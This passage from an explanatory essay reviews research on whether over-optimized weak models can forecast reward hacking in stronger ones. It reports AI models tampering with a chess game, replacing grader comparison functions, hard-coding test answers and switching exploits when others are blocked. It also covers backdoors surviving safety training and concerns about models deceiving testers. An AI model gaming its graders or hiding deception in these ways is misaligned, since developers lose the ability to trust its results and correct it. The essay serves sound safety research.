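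This fits the idea that more demanding exploits appear later. But "absent" here means only that the researchers saw none in a limited sample. The four types covered 62 problems with 64 attempts each, or about 4,000 attempts per early checkpoint, and finding no exploits in that many attempts is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.08%. The hints were the same throughout, so the increase must reflect a growing tendency to use the information, not new access to it.

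EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, but for only 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed grader accepted. A word search can miss deliberate exploits described in other terms, but the pattern matches Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the model at first treated its exploits as correct solutions.

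EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would exploit a grader. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits and used the first few words of the copy's reasoning to start the original model off. At the first checkpoint, the original model used an exploit in 4.1% of attempts when given five such words and in 18.6% when given 100, compared with about 0.03% unaided. But it would typically write one of these five-word openings by itself only about once in seven million attempts. Estimates based on this deliberate route to an exploit were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000 at early checkpoints, because most of the actual exploits came about in other ways.

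The trend in these estimates over the first checkpoints did perfectly predict which exploits would later become common. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, since it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material. The study also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. The exploits might have appeared in a different order under reinforcement learning, and some might never have appeared without the hints.

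### Supplying the missing knowledge

If a weak model lacks a fact, a researcher can put it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples. This helps distinguish a model that can't carry out an exploit from one that can but normally doesn't. In a 2025 chess experiment, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against a strong opponent in an environment where they could also tamper with the game. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered without encouragement. Some ordinary chat models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not win. That hint didn't explain how to tamper, so these models presumably already had the skill.

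EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier report on the same collection of exploits, shows a similar difference between model families. After fine-tuning on 13 types of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of the exploits from 13 new types when prompted to look for hacks. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The models were about equally able to find the exploits and differed mainly in how readily they used them. A researcher who tested only Qwen, without asking it to hack, might have wrongly concluded that these exploits were too difficult for it.

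EleutherAI also found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were exceptions, such as an exploit that replaces the grader's comparison functions, which both models found only after fine-tuning. Qwen 3 4B missed many types of exploit even with help. So hints and examples can make up for a missing fact or a low propensity to exploit the grader, but they may not be enough when a model lacks the general skill to use them.

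Giving a weak model the knowledge it lacks helps researchers study known exploits but not discover new ones, as with the small doses of cheating examples in the section on reinforcement learning. Researchers can make the model use an exploit, measure the damage and test whether a fix works. But a high success rate with hints doesn't show how long the model would have needed to find the exploit alone. In the function-name example, a hint that gives the name replaces about 200 billion guesses with one.

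Teaching a model one exploit can also make it less useful for later searches. After step 180 of their main experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained a copy of the model on rewards from the gold evaluator, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. Its understanding score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed proxy after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A search for new exploits should therefore go back to a model that has not learned the old one. Blocking the old exploit redirects the search, but only to exploits the model can find. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of their three known exploits, the model switched to the third, which then made up 85% to 91% of its hacking.

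A general instruction to look for flaws in the grader reveals less than a specific hint. It makes a model more likely to try many exploits without naming any of them, so a weak model that finds one has still worked out most of it on its own. This only holds if the specific facts don't appear elsewhere in the prompt. EleutherAI's problems contained hints even when the prompt didn't ask the model to hack, so its results can't show which exploits the models would have discovered from the environment alone.

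## Using over-optimized weak models to predict how stronger models will fail

A developer who has collected a weak model's exploits still needs to know which of them a stronger model will use and what new ones it will find. Researchers can't yet predict either in general, but they have had some success predicting two narrower things: when a known exploit will take over a larger model's training, and how a single model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested.

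### Small training runs that predict larger ones

The closest direct test so far is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a simulator that uses training runs of a small model to predict when reward hacking will become dominant in a larger one. Deng and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. The loophole was the replaceable test function described in the section on reinforcement learning, which Qwen3-4B exploited. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

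For each problem, SimHack stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It doesn't represent the model's parameters. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities, compares their rewards as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. The size of each adjustment comes from real training runs, which show, for example, how much a rewarded hack on one problem raises the hacking rate on others.

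Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, all with the same training recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on the larger model. These recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. They ran each recipe ten times to check the predictions. For comparison, they used the median onset of five real runs to predict the median of the other five.

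SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from the five real runs. Its ranking of the recipes from earliest to latest onset had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking, compared with 0.67 for the five runs. It was barely better than the five runs at predicting unusually early onsets, which matter to a developer who wants to stop training in time.

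The simulator can beat real runs of the recipe it predicts partly because of how the two are compared. If five of the ten runs happen to reach onset late, the other five are early by comparison, so each half's average differs from the other's by about twice as much as it differs from the average of all ten. A forecast equal to the average of all ten would have roughly half the baseline's error, or about 12%. SimHack did about this well, which is impressive, but the test understates how useful five real runs are. One recipe also had zero error for both methods, presumably because its runs never reached onset and so all received the same value. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the baseline.

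Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to choose four new orderings of the problems, then ran them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems without hacking before that point. Hacking set in earlier when training started with the easiest problems or when the models generated more answers per problem.

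A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. An exposure audit like that of Lyu and colleagues may therefore identify the first exploit without predicting when it will become dominant. The frequency of a failure can also be misleading. In a second environment, the model could earn the reward by passing the examples in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those examples, ordinary mistakes were much more common than hard-coded answers, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. SimHack's estimates of which problems most spread hacking pointed to hard-coded answers, including a program that returned 580986 for an example's inputs and 0 for almost everything else.

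The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three average runs of the larger model. However, SimHack also needed data on the larger model's initial behaviour. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 of its answers to each problem, about a million in total, which is roughly as many as it writes in 20 average training runs. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples were used for all eight recipes, but a developer can't collect them until the larger model exists.

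The researchers also knew both loopholes in advance and had detectors for them, and the two models faced the same loopholes, so SimHack didn't have to discover any. If the larger model had found a different exploit, the simulator could only have classified it as "other". When the initial samples contain no hacks on a problem, SimHack assigns hacking a small positive probability, so the predicted onset of an exploit absent from all the samples would depend partly on an arbitrary number.

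The small model's runs also used no extra optimization, and the larger model is only about seven times as large. The results are good evidence that rewards amplify a known exploit similarly in both models, but they don't show that optimizing the small model more would reveal what the larger one will discover.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that appear only at the larger scale. (This Jones is not the author of the Hex experiments.) They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that seems harmless may have a probability of one in a million, and the developer can measure this even if the behaviour never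 appears in testing.

Most of the risk often comes from the worst few queries. Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and define its score as

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values among many random draws, suggests that when ψ is high, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line for this relationship to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

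In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
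| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

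One experiment tested whether many queries from a cheaper model can replace fewer queries from a better one. The attacker could use either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write queries, and wanted the single query most likely to produce the harmful output. The forecasts were right about which option would do better in 63% of the 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, they correctly predicted that ten times as many queries from Haiku would do better, even though Sonnet's results improved faster with each extra query. A weaker model given more queries can therefore sometimes be the better choice for finding flaws in a fixed target.

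The method extrapolates over the number of queries to one model, and it can't be extended to a more capable model in the same way. It works because the later queries go to the same model and come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so the worst of 100,000 queries is an extreme case of something the developer has already sampled. A new model gives every query a new probability, and nothing in the theory connects its line to the old model's. Jones and colleagues didn't even test a change in the kinds of queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning that made such forecasts more accurate in all 60 held-out combinations of model size, random seed and forecasting method, but this approach also requires access to the model.

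A researcher could instead measure several model sizes and extend the trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as a power of model size. It proves that if the total effort is a sum of such powers, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the effort grows in large ones. Suppose a small model needs 99 units of effort for one failure, growing as size to the power 0.4, and 1 unit for another, growing as size to the power 1.2. The total at first appears to grow as size to the power 0.41. For a model 1,000 times larger, this trend predicts about 1,700 units, but the correct figure is about 5,500, and the second failure accounts for 72% of it.

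Canale ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It found that the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48 overall, but the local exponent approached 1 among the largest models. This fits the warning, although the pilot covers only one model family and simple two-choice questions.

### Testing the idea on models that already exist

Researchers could find out how well weak models predict strong ones by making the forecast after the fact. They already know some of the exploits that recent models use, and many earlier models are still available. The test would have five steps:

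1. List the exploits that a strong model used on some proxy under ordinary optimization. Group them by the flaw they rely on, and record how often the model used each one and how much damage it did.
2. Choose an earlier model whose training data contains no description of these exploits. Give it the same proxy, tools and file access as the strong model, but much more sampling, search or training. Fix the budget in advance, for example by matching the strong model's total compute.
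3. Have people who haven't seen the strong model's list collect and group the weak model's exploits.
4. Calculate the share of the strong model's exploits that the weak model found, and the share of the weak model's exploits that the strong model never uses.
5. Repeat the test with an ordinary budget, to see what the extra search added, and with models further behind the strong one.

The following results are invented. The strong model uses 20 types of exploit.

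| Gap in training compute | Weak model's budget | Types it found | Types shared with the strong model | Strong model's types recovered | Weak model's types that the strong model never uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Heavy | 24 | 16 | 80% | 33% |
| 30-fold | Ordinary | 10 | 7 | 35% | 30% |
| 30-fold | Heavy | 30 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| 300-fold | Heavy | 40 | 5 | 25% | 88% |

At the 30-fold gap, extra search raised the number of useful warnings from 7 to 12. It also added 15 exploits that the strong model never uses, or three for every new warning. Whether the extra search is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check an exploit and how bad it would be to miss one.

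A single test of this kind would be imprecise. If the weak model recovers 12 of 20 exploit types, the 95% confidence interval for its true recovery rate is about 36% to 81%. Researchers would therefore need many exploit types and several proxies. They would also need to count how often the strong model uses each type. In the invoice example, a list that included the stored answers but not the altered test runner would cover half of the exploit types but almost none of the strong model's behaviour.

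Short runs would distort both shares. Roth and colleagues' models often found the planted answer only after several games. If researchers stop either model too early, they will count exploits as missed that the weak model could have found, or dismiss exploits that the strong model would eventually have used. Planted exploits like those in the games would make detection automatic, but they can't show whether a weak model would find a flaw that nobody planned.

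A search of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no study of this test. The search did not cover forums or company blogs, so such a study may exist. AISI's comparisons of older and newer models with equal budgets have a similar design, but they measure the number of solved tasks, not exploits.

### Missed exploits and junk exploits

A forecast from a weak model can miss exploits that the strong model uses, or include exploits that the strong model never uses. Jones and colleagues describe both errors in methods that find rare behaviours by optimizing for them. The optimizer may miss cases because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best solution, and it may find cases too rare to come up in practice.

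Exploits that the weak model misses give developers false assurance. Suppose, in the invented test with a 30-fold gap, developers repair all 30 flaws that the weak model found and then search again. The weak model now finds nothing, but eight of the strong model's exploits still work. These eight are unlikely to be a random selection. For example, the weak model might have found 11 of the 12 exploits that need only luck, but only one of the eight that depend on understanding the grader. The repairs would then push the strong model towards the exploits that the developers know least about, much as Beigi and colleagues' model switched to its third exploit when they blocked the other two.

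General safety training may not remove a failure that nobody has identified. Canale gave models of five sizes a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. When he used the known trigger in training, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Safety training without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes.

Junk exploits take up time that developers could spend on repairs that matter. Deng and colleagues point to reports that reward hacks have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them. If a team can repair only ten of the weak model's 30 flaws and can't tell which are junk, it will on average fix four that the strong model uses, leaving 16 of that model's 20 exploits available. Ordinary bugs that weak tests miss probably make up much of the junk, since weak models produce so many of them. Junk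 can also hide an important exploit, because training and evolutionary search both tend to concentrate on whichever exploit they find first.

A stronger model won't necessarily outgrow the failures of a weak one, since some hacking remained even in Yao and colleagues' largest model with the better reward. A junk exploit may also reveal a flaw that a strong model would use differently. For example, if a weak model deletes a test file and a strong model quietly edits one, making the file read-only stops both. Grouping exploits by the flaw they use will therefore make a forecast look better than grouping them by the exact output, and it is more sensible for planning repairs.

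Even if a weak model correctly predicts an exploit, the stronger model may need a different fix. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training models to be more consistent would suppress bad behaviours. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, 58% of runs reduced reward hacking. At 70 billion, none of the ten runs did, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models may carry out their hacking strategies more coherently, which makes the strategies harder to disrupt. The same training reduced another problem, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour, in 61% of the smaller models' runs and in all ten at 70 billion. The small models would therefore have been a poor guide in both cases, although the 58% result was only weak evidence that the training reduced reward hacking.

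### Why a found failure is stronger evidence than a clean result

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a proxy has a serious flaw, and that heavy search with a weak model would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the search returns an exploit, the developer can run it and check that the proxy accepts it even though it fails the true objective. This proves that the flaw exists, whichever model found it. If the search returns nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 90% to 78%. Finding nothing is strong evidence against a flaw only if the search would almost certainly have found one, and nobody knows how likely that is without retrospective tests.

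An exploit is less conclusive evidence of what the strong model will do. Suppose the strong model has a 50% chance of hacking on a given task, and the weak model's search finds an exploit on 60% of the tasks where the strong model will hack and on some of the tasks where it won't.

| Search finds an exploit where the strong model won't hack | Chance the strong model hacks, after an exploit is found | Chance the strong model hacks, after a clean result |
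|---|---|---|
| On 10% of tasks | 86% | 31% |
| On 50% of tasks | 55% | 44% |

If junk is rare, finding an exploit is strong evidence about the strong model, and a clean result is weaker evidence. The developer learns little about the strong model from either result if junk is common, although each confirmed exploit still reveals a flaw that someone can fix. A broader search finds more of the real exploits but also more junk, so it may predict the strong model's behaviour less accurately than a smaller search.

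### Will the dangerous failures appear early enough to study?

Researchers have argued for years about whether weaker systems can show the failures that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues the pessimistic side in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He accepts that developers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to be dangerous. But he argues that moving to a much higher level of intelligence is a drastic change that gives a system new options, so problems may first appear there or return after an early patch suppressed them. He adds that nobody can learn from an error at that level if it kills everyone.

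He supports this with a rough estimate. One problem he expects is that very capable systems will deliberately deceive their programmers by acting more aligned than they are. Nobody knows when this will appear relative to other problems. If we guess that it comes in the middle, about half of the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive. Other problems may appear only when the danger is real. For instance, a system that can't overpower its programmers has no occasion to show what it would do if it could.

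Yudkowsky considers producing these problems early, which is the purpose of over-optimizing a weak model. For this to help, he says, researchers must foresee all the problems that will appear later, produce all of them in advance, and find solutions that still work on the real versions. They may also foresee or produce problems that never appear later. In the terms used above, his conditions allow junk exploits but not missed ones. He thinks meeting all three sounds hard.

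The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to carry over from very weak systems to very strong ones. If he is right, the 3-fold gap in the invented table is a better guide than the 300-fold one.

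Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance too. He concedes that failing to solve it would hide the other problems, but argues that this barely changes the overall odds, because that failure would be fatal anyway, and solving deception would let researchers study whatever comes next. His argument assumes that researchers can tell whether they have solved it. A system that deceives its testers passes their tests, so passing is weaker evidence of success for deception than for any other failure.

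In a later discussion, Christiano said that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous, and can measure whether a remedy works. His opponent replied that remedies may break once models work in the outside world. For instance, a model that keeps notes on the internet may store information where tools that inspect its parameters can't find it. Other readers doubted that gradual progress would leave enough time. Christiano sees a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months. He also acknowledges that we won't learn clearly from experiments which analogies between weak and strong systems are right.

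SimHack supports Christiano on the narrow point that a small model can tell researchers something useful about a larger model's reward hacking, at least when both already show the same exploit. The reversal at 70 billion parameters gives some support to Yudkowsky's concern that solutions won't carry over. Retrospective tests could add evidence on his second condition, that researchers can produce later problems in advance. If recovery falls gradually as the gap between models widens, developers who always test on a slightly weaker model would have some reason for confidence. A sudden drop at some capability level would favour Yudkowsky. But every such test compares models that people have already run safely, and he is most worried about the step from the last safe model to the first dangerous one.
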